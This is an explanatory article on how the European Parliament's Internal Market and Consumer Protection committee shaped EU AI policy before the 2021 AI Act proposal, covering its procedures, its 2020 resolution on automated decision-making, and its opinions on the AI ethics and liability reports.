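# The European Parliament's Internal Market Committee and AI before the AI Act proposal

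## What is IMCO, and what could it do about AI before there was a bill?

The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) is one of the European Parliament's twenty standing committees. It prepares Parliament's position on consumer rights and on the laws that let goods and services move between EU countries. In 2020 it prepared three texts about AI. One was a resolution on automated decision-making, the use of software to make decisions about people, such as setting a price or refusing credit, with little or no human involvement. The other two were opinions, a form of written advice, on reports that the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) was drafting about the ethics of AI and civil liability for the harm it causes.

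Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most EU laws; Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend and adopt them. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on 21 April 2021, and five parliamentary committees, including IMCO, then competed over Parliament's work on it. Before the proposal, IMCO's members could question the Commission, support requests for legislation and advise colleagues on other committees. The influence of these actions depended on the committee's remit and the procedure it used.

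### What fell to IMCO and what did not

The annex that divides subjects among Parliament's committees dates from a decision of January 2014, and none of its twenty entries mentions AI. In the May 2023 edition of Parliament's rules (European Parliament, 2023), IMCO covers the coordination of national laws on the free movement of goods, "including the harmonisation of technical standards", the right of businesses to set up in another member state, and the freedom to provide services, except financial and postal ones. It also covers the working of the single market, including its digital side, the economic interests of consumers, and the enforcement of single-market rules and consumer rights. EU Monitor's *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO)* (2021) has the same list in January 2021, three months before the AI Act proposal.

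AI therefore came within IMCO's remit mostly as something for sale. A toy with a voice assistant is a good, so it has to meet safety rules and technical standards, and national authorities have to check that it does (the EU calls this market surveillance). An online shop affects consumers' economic interests if it charges customers more when their profiles suggest they can afford it. The exception for financial services also mattered, because refusing someone credit is a standard example of an automated decision. IMCO could treat the refusal as a consumer matter, but the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs was responsible for financial services regulation.

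Other committees had claims to AI that were at least as good. JURI handles civil and commercial law, including who pays when a machine causes harm. Its responsibilities also include the item that comes closest to naming AI, "ethical questions related to new technologies", although it must share that work with the other committees concerned. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) covers fundamental rights, personal data, police cooperation and most forms of discrimination outside the workplace. The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) covers industrial policy, research and information technology, and the Committee on Culture and Education (CULT) covers audiovisual policy. A single smart speaker could concern most of them: IMCO for the safety of the device and the terms of sale, LIBE for the recordings it makes, JURI for a lawsuit if it catches fire,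 and ITRE for the research behind it.

The overlap caused friction early in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. In July 2019 JURI's members planned to invite someone from the Commission's expert group on AI to present its ethics guidelines, according to committee minutes from the European Parliament (2019). On 3 September IMCO's coordinators, the members who speak for each political group in the committee, agreed to hold their own hearing on AI and blockchain. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2019) of IMCO's September meeting link that hearing to a coming Commission proposal on the machinery directive, a product-safety law clearly within IMCO's remit. Other committees nevertheless objected. Five weeks later the chair told the coordinators that there was still no solution, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2019) of the November meeting.

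### The procedures and whom they bind

IMCO could act in several ways, which differed a good deal in force. The rules covering them have the same numbers in the 2019 and 2023 editions of the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure*; the details here come from the 2023 edition.

IMCO's quickest option was an oral question followed by a resolution. Under Rule 136, a committee, a political group or enough individual members can put a question to the Commission for an answer before the full Parliament. They send it to Parliament's President, who passes it to the Conference of Presidents, made up of the President and the leaders of the political groups. The Conference decides whether to put the question on the agenda, and a question left off for three months lapses. The Commission must receive a scheduled question at least a week before the sitting, where a member presents it and the Commission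 answers. Rule 136(5) allows Parliament to close the matter by voting on a resolution, which a committee may propose.

IMCO took this route in February 2020. The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on automated decision-making processes* (2020) is dated 6 February and carries the name of Petra De Sutter, then IMCO's chair, on behalf of the committee. Such a resolution states Parliament's view but is not binding. The Commission has to answer the question, but it need not propose any of the measures the resolution calls for. This route gave the committee more independence than an own-initiative report would have. Such a report needs the permission of the Conference of Presidents, and other committees can ask to give opinions on it or dispute who should write it. A question needs only a place on the agenda, though political groups can still table rival motions.

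Parliament can make a more formal request for a Commission proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, following the procedure in Rule 47. The committee responsible for the subject first needs permission from the Conference of Presidents, which has two months to decide. The committee then writes a legislative-initiative report, which must name a legal basis for the law and recommend what it should contain. The resolution passes only with a majority of all Parliament's members, present or not, which meant 353 votes when there were 705 members. Parliament may set a deadline for the proposal. The Commission is then supposed to reply within three months with a formal communication stating what it intends to do.

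The Commission can still refuse such a request, but Article 225 obliges it to give reasons. Both of the JURI reports on which IMCO advised in 2020 were requests of this kind. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) has an annex containing a complete draft law, which the Commission was free to reject. The committee responsible also controls the procedure, and on ethics and liability that was JURI, so IMCO had to persuade JURI to include its ideas.

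IMCO ordinarily contributed to another committee's file through an opinion under Rule 56. The lead committee drafts Parliament's position and sends it to the full Parliament for a vote, and an opinion is another committee's proposed wording for that draft. An opinion on a bill takes the form of amendments, while an opinion on any other report suggests wording for parts of the resolution. The lead committee must wait for the opinion until an agreed deadline, vote on its contents and attach it to the final report, but it may reject every proposal. The advising committee cannot then table those proposals again before the full Parliament, because Rule 56 bars it from tabling amendments there. It must also keep to its own remit, which for IMCO meant products, services and consumers.

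Rule 57 creates a stronger position, that of associated committee. The Conference of Presidents grants it when a subject falls almost equally to two or more committees, or when different parts of it fall to different ones. The committees agree a timetable, and their chairs identify which parts of the text fall within one committee's exclusive competence and which are shared. Where the associated committee has exclusive competence, the lead committee must accept its amendments without a vote. If it does not, the associated committee can table them directly in the full Parliament. On shared parts, the lead committee can reject the associated committee's amendments, but the associated committee may then table them in the full Parliament. The full Parliament votes on the whole text and is not bound by the associated committee's position. IMCO had this status on JURI's ethics report, along with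 LIBE and the committees on foreign affairs and transport.

Rule 58 lets committees lead jointly, but only when the subject cannot be divided among them and the Conference of Presidents considers it of major importance. The rapporteurs, the members who write a committee's text, produce a single draft, which the committees debate and vote on together, with their chairs presiding jointly. No committee can use the powers of a lead committee alone. Joint leadership is the largest gain the rules allow a committee that would otherwise give advice, but it reduces the power of one that expected to lead by itself.

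When committees disagree about any of this, the Conference of Committee Chairs recommends a solution and the Conference of Presidents decides. Parliament has since changed the system. Under rules in force since 16 July 2024, the President can refer a bill to as many as three committees, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2024). Rule 59 now covers joint leadership, and Parliament's current chapter on committee procedure contains no rule on associated committees.

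### AI policy up to the AI Act proposal

IMCO had advised on AI before 2020. On 16 February 2017 Parliament adopted a legislative-initiative resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux had drafted for JURI. Dita Charanzová drafted IMCO's opinion, which the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* reproduces in full. IMCO asked that robots need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, with effective market surveillance and national powers to order recalls. It also called for common standards and for product-safety and consumer-protection rules to cover robots. IMCO gave an ordinary opinion and was not an associated committee; the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) lists the transport committee and LIBE in that role.

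On 12 February 2019, Parliament adopted a second resolution, on industrial policy for AI and robotics. The vote was 572 to 54, with 45 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*. ITRE led, and IMCO again advised. The European Parliament's *Résolution sur une politique industrielle européenne globale sur l'intelligence artificielle* cites opinions from four committees, including IMCO. Charanzová was again IMCO's rapporteur, according to Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files.

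Two months later, on 8 April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had set up, published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In its February 2020 motion, IMCO called such guidance a starting point and asked for a check on whether existing consumer, data-protection and product law was adequate for AI.

The Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020, a week after Parliament had adopted IMCO's resolution. In a white paper, the Commission explains what it might propose and invites reactions. It published a strategy for data and a general paper on Europe's digital future at the same time, and Parliament's committees disagreed into the autumn about who should respond to the three. The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2020), the Finnish version of IMCO's minutes for 26 and 27 October, records that on 2 October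 the Conference of Committee Chairs recommended how to divide the work. IMCO would lead a report on barriers in the digital single market and "improving the use of AI for European consumers", and ITRE would lead on data, with IMCO as one of four associated committees. The Conference of Presidents agreed on 15 October.

IMCO thus led a report with AI in its title six months before the AI Act proposal. The success was limited because the title confined the AI part to consumers and six other committees had associated status. These included JURI, LIBE, ITRE and CULT, the other parties to the later dispute over the AI Act. IMCO had complained that the recommendation did not recognise its leading role on e-commerce and services.

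According to the same minutes, the members confirmed Anna Cavazzini, of the Greens/EFA group, as chair by acclamation on 26 October 2020. She succeeded De Sutter, who had led the committee since 2019 and had tabled the February resolution in its name. The committee had finished its three AI texts of 2020 by then, and Cavazzini was chair when the AI Act proposal arrived.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
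| 11 October 2016 | IMCO adopts its opinion on robotics (35 for, 1 against, 1 abstention) |
| 16 February 2017 | Parliament adopts the robotics resolution |
| 12 February 2019 | Parliament adopts the industrial-policy resolution (572 for, 54 against, 45 abstentions) |
| 8 April 2019 | The expert group publishes its ethics guidelines |
| 6 February 2020 | IMCO tables its motion on automated decision-making |
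| 12 February 2020 | Parliament adopts the resolution |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes the White Paper on AI |
| 8 October 2020 | JURI tables its ethics report, with IMCO as an associated committee |
| 15 October 2020 | The Conference of Presidents gives IMCO the lead on the report about the digital single market and AI for consumers |
| 20 October 2020 | Parliament adopts the resolutions on AI ethics and civil liability |
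| 26 October 2020 | Anna Cavazzini becomes chair of IMCO |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |

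## What did the February 2020 resolution ask for?

Parliament's resolution on automated decision-making has sixteen paragraphs. Parliament asked the Commission outright for new legislation in only one of them, which concerns product safety. In most of the others, it asked the Commission to watch how recent laws were working or to look for gaps in them, or it said how automated systems should treat people but did not ask anyone to act.

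### From the draft to the adopted text

IMCO made its chair, Petra De Sutter, rapporteur on 6 November 2019, according to Parltrack's *Resolution on automated decision-making processes* (2020). On 21 January 2020, De Sutter presented her *Draft motion for a resolution on Automated decision-making processes*, with parts on consumers, products, services and data. The committee approved it two days later by 39 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. All the members supported the accompanying oral question, Sophie Petitjean reported in *Artificial intelligence* for the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

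The motion that the European Parliament published on 6 February has the same sixteen paragraphs as the draft, with small changes of wording. For example, the draft asked the Commission to "examine" the existence of regulatory gaps, and the motion uses "check" instead. The vote was unopposed and the text hardly changed, which suggests that the political groups had settled most of their differences before 21 January.

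The full Parliament debated the motion on 10 February and adopted it on 12 February by a show of hands. The text in the Polish edition of the Official Journal, the European Parliament's *Zautomatyzowane procesy podejmowania decyzji* (2020), differs from the motion in two substantive ways. The final paragraph no longer requires Parliament's President to send the resolution to the "social partners" (employers' organisations and trade unions). The other change explains the puzzling headline of Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence* (2020), according to which Parliament did this "by deleting reference to data protection".

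Recital D, one of the lettered statements before the numbered paragraphs, lists the laws that the EU should examine to see whether they can cope with AI. In the draft and the motion, these were consumer law, "data protection legislation", product safety law and market surveillance law. The adopted version leaves out data protection, as does the list in an English summary by Wahl (2020), in *EP*. Parliament withdrew only the suggestion that data protection law might need checking. It still names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in two later paragraphs, and in one of them it calls the protection of personal data under the GDPR imperative.

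It is unclear who wanted the deletion. Parltrack lists two roll-call votes. Parliament rejected amendment 3 by 489 votes to 139, with 18 abstentions, and amendment 5 by 437 to 179, with 26 abstentions. The deletion passed, so it must have been adopted in a separate vote that did not record members' names. Supporters of the GDPR, which had applied only since May 2018, may have feared that a review would reopen it. Members of LIBE, the committee responsible for personal data, may also have disliked an IMCO text that called for a check on their law. Both explanations are guesses based only on the wording.

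### Which parts called for new law

| Part of the resolution | New law | Monitoring or review | Principles with no request attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers (paragraphs 1–5) | None | Disclosure of personalised prices; the ban on unjustified geo-blocking; gaps in consumer rights; rules on settling disputes out of court | Consumers should know how a system works and how to reach a human |
| Products (6–8) | Adapted safety rules; updated liability rules "if necessary" | The Product Liability Directive; a common risk assessment scheme for enforcement | Regulation should be risk-based |
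| Services (9–11) | None | Professional training, by national authorities | Existing rules apply to automated services too; humans can overrule decisions |
| Data and algorithms (12–15) | None | Powers of market surveillance authorities; rules on how platforms rank offers | Data should be unbiased and algorithms explainable; consumers should be able to seek human review |

Paragraph 6 makes the firm request, which is to revise product safety rules. It names the directives on machinery, toys, radio equipment and low-voltage electrical goods, along with the General Product Safety Directive, which covers products that have no EU safety law of their own. Parliament reasoned that a product with automated decision-making may change after it goes on sale. A toy robot could meet every requirement when it is sold and behave differently a year later, after learning from its owner. Parliament wanted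 the revised rules to make clear what manufacturers had to do and how people should use such products.

Parliament was more cautious about liability. In paragraph 8, it asked the Commission to review the 1985 Product Liability Directive and to consider adapting the terms "product", "damage" and "defect" and the rules on who has to prove what. The Commission was to make proposals only if the review showed they were needed.

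In paragraph 7, Parliament called for a risk-based approach to regulation. Its request was much narrower than the AI Act, which the same phrase could describe. Parliament wanted the Commission to develop a risk assessment scheme so that national authorities would enforce product-safety law consistently, and member states to include harmonised strategies for managing AI risks in their market surveillance plans. Inspectors in Portugal and Poland, for example, would judge the dangers of the same talking doll by the same method. The paragraph does not set out classes of risk, list banned uses or call for heavier legal duties for riskier systems.

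Parliament started from the existing law on services. In paragraph 9, it listed five laws, including the Services Directive and the GDPR, that already covered many of the questions raised by automated services, and added that the same rules should apply whether or not a service is automated. In paragraph 10, it said that humans must always be "ultimately responsible for, and able to overrule" decisions in banking and in professional services such as medicine, law and accounting. For example, someone at a bank should be able to grant a loan that the bank's software has refused. In that paragraph, Parliament did not ask the Commission to put this requirement into law, and it did not mention shops, landlords or employers.

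Parliament's press office made the principle sound broader in its release on the committee vote, reproduced as Finextra's *European MEPs demand strong set of consumer rights in AI roll out*. That release applied it to automated decisions generally, "especially" those in the professions and banking. The office quoted the limits correctly in its release after the final vote, which appeared as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*. Paragraph 13 covers other consumer decisions. It calls for people to be able to seek human review and redress, but only where an automated decision is "final and permanent".

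During the debate, Patrick Breyer of the Greens/EFA group pointed to another weakness in rules of this kind, according to the European Parliament's record of the sitting, *Fullständigt förhandlingsreferat* (2020). He said that a human often formally takes the decision but relies on a figure an algorithm produced, and that the existing transparency guarantees covered only decisions taken by machines. He wanted transparency wherever algorithms influence a decision. A bank clerk who can overrule a credit score but never does so would satisfy the wording of paragraph 10 without making the customer any better off.

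Paragraph 14 returns to products, specifically the safety of those with automated decision-making. To check whether such a product is safe, market surveillance authorities need to understand how it reaches its decisions, so its algorithms should be "adequately transparent" and explainable to them. For example, an inspector investigating why a robotic lawnmower failed to stop for a child would need to know how it recognises obstacles, which testing its blades and battery would not reveal. Petitjean considered this the most ambitious provision of the committee's text, but it only invites the Commission to assess whether the authorities should have more powers, and it does not give buyers a right to an explanation.

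### A personalised price

Suppose a booking site offers a hotel room to one customer for €100 and to another for €120, because it infers from the second customer's phone and browsing history that she will pay more. The Better Enforcement Directive, which the EU had adopted in November 2019, requires the site to tell her that it has personalised the price by automated means, but not what other people pay or which of her data raised the price. This requirement did not yet apply when Parliament voted, because member states had until 28 May 2022 to bring it into effect.

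Paragraph 2 of the resolution leaves that duty as it was and urges the Commission to monitor it closely. Paragraph 1 adds that consumers dealing with an automated system should be told how it functions, how to reach a human with the power to decide, and how to have its decisions checked and corrected. On the booking site, the customer would get some explanation of how the pricing system works and a way to contact an employee who could change the price. If the extra €20 depended on her nationality or place of residence, paragraph 3 would also be relevant, since it asks the Commission to ensure that automated decisions do not bypass the Geo-blocking Regulation. The right to human review in paragraph 13 would probably not help her, because it applies to final and permanent decisions and she can turn the offer down.

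She would still have no right to the €100 price. The site could keep personalising its prices as long as it disclosed this, and even on the extra information in paragraph 1, Parliament said only what it believed should happen and did not ask for legislation. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2018) had wanted more: a right to object to automated decisions, a right to contest them, and transparency about the parameters on which offers are based. The resolution comes closest to BEUC's position on contesting decisions. Recital C lists consumers' ability to opt out of automated processes among the challenges, but none of the numbered paragraphs gives them a way to do it.

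Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate Party member, gave a similar example when he explained the resolution on kolaja.eu (2020). He wrote that a hotel-booking platform had offered more expensive deals to people using more expensive mobile devices. A rule about personalised prices clearly covers charging someone more for the same room, but it may not cover showing them more expensive hotels. Paragraph 15 is more relevant to how hotels are shown, because it asks the Commission to monitor the rules on how platforms rank what they display. Kolaja also wanted providers to have to prove that their systems did not discriminate. The resolution mentions the burden of proof only in connection with defective products, so its wording on this would not help the hotel customer.

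### How it was received

The Greens/EFA group claimed the resolution as its own. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, names Alexandra Geese as the initiator, and she called the majority for strong rights against discrimination a huge success. In the same release, De Sutter complained that the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the centre-right EPP had blocked the inclusion of sustainability and climate goals, and she asked the Commission to consider AI's environmental impact and energy use. One or both of the amendments that failed on 12 February may have dealt with this, but the voting record lists them only by number.

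Speakers from the three larger groups supported the motion's general direction, and some wanted it to go further. Jiří Pospíšil of the EPP said that he disliked excessive European regulation but that AI needed comprehensive common rules, especially on who is responsible to consumers for harm. Brando Benifei, a Socialist, wanted people always to be able to review and reverse automated decisions, without the limits in paragraphs 10 and 13. Karen Melchior of Renew was pleased that the motion covered all automated decisions, not only those that used AI, since a refusal by a simple program can be just as firm. Her colleague Valter Flego proposed a label for trustworthy AI.

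Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, praised the quality of the debate and promised that the coming White Paper would take up members' questions about who makes decisions and how people can challenge those decisions. He also said that it was too early to regulate much. He wanted whatever came onto the market to respect European values and leave people free to choose. The resolution largely asked for existing law to be monitored and reviewed, so it contained little for him to oppose.

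Organisations outside Parliament described the resolution differently. Eurosmart's *AI*, a notice from a digital-security industry association, highlighted the changes to product safety and liability law and noted that the resolution was not legally binding. *European Parliament Passes Resolution for AI Oversight* (2020), from the American privacy group EPIC, emphasised safety, transparency and discrimination, but described the resolution as a call for strong rules on industrial policy for AI and robotics, which was the subject of Parliament's resolution of the previous year. The OECD's AI policy database entry, *Resolution on Automated Decision-making Processes* (2025), more accurately describes the 2020 resolution as calling for a review of existing laws.

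The resolution cites work by two Commission expert groups but no study commissioned by IMCO. It refers to the High-Level Expert Group's ethics guidelines and its June 2019 investment recommendations, and to another group's November 2019 report on liability for AI.

The resolution also left out some of the most disputed uses of AI. As Petitjean noted after the committee vote, it does not mention facial recognition, although a leaked Commission draft had raised the possibility of suspending its use for a fixed period. The uses at issue in that draft, by police and in public spaces, were far from IMCO's remit. Two days after the final vote, the Council of the EU's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2020) listed the resolution among eleven non-legislative acts from that week's session and invited ministers to take note of it.

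JURI was already preparing formal requests for legislation, which carry more legal weight than IMCO's text. Axel Voss was drafting the one on civil liability and Ibán García del Blanco the one on ethics. According to Eurosmart, three JURI members launched their own package of AI reports at a press conference in Strasbourg on 11 February, the day before Parliament adopted IMCO's text.

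## What did IMCO add to the October 2020 reports on AI ethics and liability?

On 7 July 2020, IMCO voted on its opinions on JURI's two requests for legislation. Alexandra Geese of the Greens/EFA group wrote the opinion on ethics, and Svenja Hahn, a German member of the Renew group, wrote the one on liability. The same day, the committee approved an opinion by Andreas Schwab for JURI on how international law applies to civil and military uses of AI.

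Parliament used IMCO's wording in both resolutions it adopted on 20 October, including most of a long paragraph on defective products. It did not follow IMCO on two larger questions: how to decide which AI systems need the strictest rules, and whether the operator of a dangerous system should pay for harm even when not at fault.

### IMCO's plan for AI ethics

IMCO approved Geese's opinion by 39 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. All five members who did not vote for it belonged to the right-wing Identity and Democracy group. JURI attached the opinion to its report, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The opinion is mostly a plan for consumer and product law. It covers "algorithmic systems" that affect consumers in the EU, including both AI and simple programs that follow fixed rules. A Californian company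 selling to people in Spain would have to comply, and IMCO considered it important that customers could contact a legal representative in the EU.

IMCO proposed sorting AI systems into risk classes, with legal duties and certification requirements that would "gradually increase with the identified risk level". Systems in the lowest class would have no additional duties, but that class would exclude any system that might harm someone, infringe their rights or affect their access to public benefits. An app that sorts holiday photos would probably qualify, but software that decides who receives housing benefit could not. The risk assessment would cover how people used the system and its possible harm to society, and would need to be repeated regularly. IMCO did not say how many classes there should be or which duties should go with each.

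IMCO wanted the EU's existing New Legislative Framework to apply to products with embedded AI. The maker of a robotic lawnmower, for example, would be responsible for its software in much the same way as for its blades. Decision 768/2008/EC, part of the framework, is a template for EU product legislation. It lists duties for producers, importers and distributors, encourages the use of technical standards and provides several levels of control, depending on how dangerous a product is. Under laws based on it, a manufacturer can often check a fairly harmless product itself but may need an independent body to check a more dangerous one.

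The committee also went further on consumer rights than it had in February. It called for consumers to have a right to know when an algorithmic system is in use, how it produces its results, what effects it may have, and how to contact a human and contest the outcome. It stated that humans must always be able to overrule automated decisions, which the February resolution had required only in banking and the professions. Consumers would also have a right to switch off or limit personalisation "where possible". A hotel customer, for example, could ask a booking site to stop personalising its prices, but the operator might reply that its system did not allow this.

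A customer who complained that an AI system had violated her rights would be entitled to an impartial human review. IMCO also wanted collective redress, in which one legal action covers many people's claims, to be available both after a violation and to challenge the introduction or continued use of a risky system. It asked the Commission to ensure that consumer organisations had enough money to help people with their cases.

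Each member state would name and fund an authority to monitor the rules, and a European market surveillance board of national authorities would coordinate the work. Inspectors would have access to documentation, algorithms and data sets, within the limits of trade-secret law. IMCO now held that inspectors should have more powers, whereas in February Parliament had only invited the Commission to assess whether they needed them.

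Some of these proposals were weaker than those the members had considered in May. Parltrack's *37 Amendments of Marion WALSMANN related to 2020/2012(INL)* (2020) includes wording that would have the board settle conflicting national decisions by qualified majority and secret vote. The adopted opinion has no such rule, so it is unclear whether the board could overrule a national authority. Walsmann, a German EPP member, also proposed that researchers, journalists and civil society groups "could", rather than "should", have access to data for studying how algorithms affect consumers, and IMCO adopted "could". A commenter on Geese's draft on the consultation website Discuto had warned about systems that track emotions through facial recognition, but IMCO mentioned neither emotion tracking nor facial recognition.

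### What reached the ethics resolution

Parliament adopted the ethics resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its summary of the *Framework of ethical aspects* resolution (2020). IMCO's clearest contribution to JURI's text comes from the only recital in IMCO's opinion, where the committee called ethical guidance such as the High-Level Expert Group's principles "a good starting point" but not enough to ensure that "businesses act fairly and guarantee effective consumer protection". Parltrack's *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2012(INL)* shows that Geese had proposed this recital as an amendment to her own draft.

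JURI adopted IMCO's sentence almost unchanged as recital Z of its report. It replaced "businesses" with "developers, deployers and users", and "consumer protection" with "the effective protection of individuals". It also added that guidance was all the more relevant to high-risk technologies. With these changes, IMCO's argument that guidance alone is not enough also covered people who are not buying anything, such as travellers misidentified by border-control software.

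JURI also took over a passage that came from Walsmann. In May she had proposed that IMCO describe rules based on European values as "a unique competitive advantage" that would contribute to prosperity and boost the internal market. IMCO adopted this, and paragraph 5 of JURI's report uses nearly the same wording. The passage was easy to accept because it supports regulation in general and doesn't propose specific rules.

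JURI's report also includes a concern that IMCO left out of its opinion. Geese had proposed that IMCO record "serious concerns" that existing EU law, including data protection law, was unfit to deal with the risks of AI. IMCO's list of laws for the Commission to examine omits data protection, which Parliament had also removed from the February resolution. Recital K of JURI's report expresses the concern in very similar words and names data protection legislation, so someone may have proposed it again in JURI.

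JURI's wording can resemble IMCO's without IMCO having influenced it. JURI considered the opinions of seven committees and produced 75 pages of compromises, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high risk technologies*. It borrowed from other committees too. For example, the transport committee's statement that human error plays a part in about 95% of road accidents became recital Q. JURI and IMCO agreed that each country should have a supervisory authority, but this was already in JURI's draft in May, when Walsmann proposed changes to it.

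The two committees differed most over risk. JURI's rapporteur, Ibán García del Blanco, attached a draft law with an "exhaustive and cumulative" list of eight high-risk sectors and fourteen high-risk uses. The sectors include employment, healthcare, transport and finance, and the uses include recruitment, granting loans, medical treatment and automated driving. "Cumulative" means that a system is high-risk only if both its sector and its use are listed. Recruitment software meets both conditions, but a program that plans a hospital's cleaning rota meets only the first. High-risk systems would have to pass an assessment, after which the national authority would issue a European certificate of ethical compliance.

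A company could look itself up in JURI's list, whereas IMCO's scale would have required someone to judge each system. The list was less exact than JURI claimed, however, since one entry reads "Trading, brokering, taxation, etc." It also left out much of what IMCO dealt with, including shops and toys, so neither a booking site's pricing software nor a child's talking doll would have needed the compulsory assessment. On IMCO's scale, the doll could not be in the lowest class if it might harm a child. JURI's approach was closer to that of the Commission, which had been consulting on specific duties for high-risk AI and a voluntary label for the rest.

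The requested law also lacked IMCO's graduated duties and its oversight board. García del Blanco had wanted a European agency for AI, and his explanatory statement still refers to one, but Recital AB only asks the Commission to find "an appropriate solution" for coordination. Parliament's summary says that the Commission or other EU bodies would coordinate the national authorities, and that the Commission would act as "a centre of expertise" promoting the exchange of information. IMCO had asked for a European centre of expertise with the same task, so that part of its plan survived as a job for the Commission. The summary lists a general right to redress but does not mention collective actions or a right to switch off personalisation. Because it covers only the main points, these omissions are better evidence of Parliament's priorities than of what it rejected.

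### Liability: from the May draft to the July vote

IMCO gave an ordinary opinion on the liability report. JURI did not mark IMCO as an associated committee, and Parltrack lists it only as a committee giving an opinion. Yet in February Parliament had referred the Commission's own report on AI safety and liability to IMCO as lead committee, according to Parltrack's *Safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence, the Internet of Things* (2020).

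For IMCO, Hahn wrote mainly about claims against manufacturers under the Product Liability Directive, while JURI's rapporteur, Axel Voss, wrote mainly about claims against operators. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, she might claim against its manufacturer under the Directive. She would not have to prove fault, but she would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She might also claim against the delivery company that operates the robot. In most cases, national law would then require her to show that the company was at fault, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the robot moved as it did.

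Hahn's draft was cautious. According to SCL's *European Commission should assess if software should be defined as "products"* (2020), an article from a British society for technology law, she asked the Commission to consider how far the directive needed updating, whether it should cover software and whether to reverse the burden of proof. IMCO's members proposed 88 amendments, dated 27 May on Parltrack. Of those IMCO did not adopt, one would have ensured that the burden of proof never lay on the consumer, and another would have made providers automatically liable for damage to private users unless they could show that their product met the applicable standards.

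IMCO's final opinion appears in the European Parliament's *Poročilo s priporočili Komisiji o ureditvi civilne odgovornosti za področje umetne inteligence* (2020), the Slovene edition of JURI's report. IMCO approved the opinion by 39 votes to none, with 5 abstentions.

| Question | Hahn's draft, May | IMCO's opinion, July | Parliament's resolution, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Examine whether the directive needs to include it | Clarify whether the directive covers digital content and digital services | The same as IMCO |
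| Who has to prove what? | Evaluate whether, and how far, to reverse the burden of proof | Reverse it in clearly defined cases, after an assessment | Consider reversing it in clearly defined cases, after an assessment |
| Should there be strict liability for AI? | Weigh the advantages and disadvantages; consider it only in specific high-risk areas | Carefully assess a separate regime for high-risk systems | Create one for operators of high-risk systems |

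IMCO's position changed most on the burden of proof. In May Hahn asked whether the rules should change, and in July the committee asked the Commission to change them, within limits. The change would help the injured pedestrian, who is unlikely to have the technical knowledge to identify a software fault. IMCO also suggested assessing whether manufacturers should have to build products that record what they do. If a manufacturer failed to do so, or refused the victim reasonable access to the record, the law would presume the manufacturer liable unless it proved otherwise.

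The changes on software were smaller. IMCO widened the question to digital content and services and asked the Commission for a definite answer, but did not say what it should be. On strict liability, IMCO still asked only for an assessment, which was to consider the effects on small companies' ability to innovate and on the protection of the public. It added that any strict liability system should ensure that victims actually received compensation.

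### What Parliament did with the advice

IMCO's influence is easiest to see in the changes to Voss's draft of 4 May, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). In point 7, he called the Product Liability Directive effective and left any adjustments to a later review "if" they were necessary. The European Parliament (2020) adopted a much longer version as point 8 of its resolution of the same title. It still called the directive effective but said it should "nevertheless be revised to adapt it to the digital world".

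Most of what Parliament added corresponds to six points in IMCO's opinion, including the definition of a product, the burden of proof, the possibility of turning the directive into a regulation, and the need to leave room for free and open-source software. One addition came from Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate Party MEP. He proposed in May that any update of product liability should "go hand in hand" with an update of product safety law, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2014(INL)* (2020). IMCO accepted the amendment, and Parliament used the same phrase in point 8.

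Parliament repeated IMCO's call for better product traceability but left out the suggestion to use blockchain for it. It asked the Commission only to "consider" reversing the burden of proof, a slightly weaker request than IMCO's.

IMCO's caution about strict liability had little effect. Voss had already proposed strict liability for high-risk systems in May, and Parliament kept the proposal in point 14. It added a sentence from IMCO's opinion, stating that a risk-based approach "might encompass several levels of risk" and needed clear criteria and an appropriate definition of high risk. The sentence fits awkwardly there because the requested law had only two levels, high-risk systems and all others.

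Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. If the delivery robot were on the law's list of high-risk systems, its operator would have to compensate the pedestrian even if the operator had taken every reasonable care. The Parltrack summary gives the maximum compensation as €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that causes a provable economic loss. Operators of high-risk systems would also have to carry insurance, a requirement that IMCO's opinion does not mention. The operator of any other system could avoid paying by proving that it was not at fault.

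### The later history of IMCO's position

Most of the ideas Parliament took from IMCO concerned product liability, and several became law. The Commission's proposal for a new Product Liability Directive covered software, including AI, and eased the burden of proof for victims in some circumstances, as EPRS (2023) explains. The Commission also cited consistency with product safety law as one reason for the revision, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. This time IMCO and JURI led jointly, and their rapporteurs, Vlad-Marius Botoş and Pascal Arimont, had both voted for Hahn's opinion in 2020.

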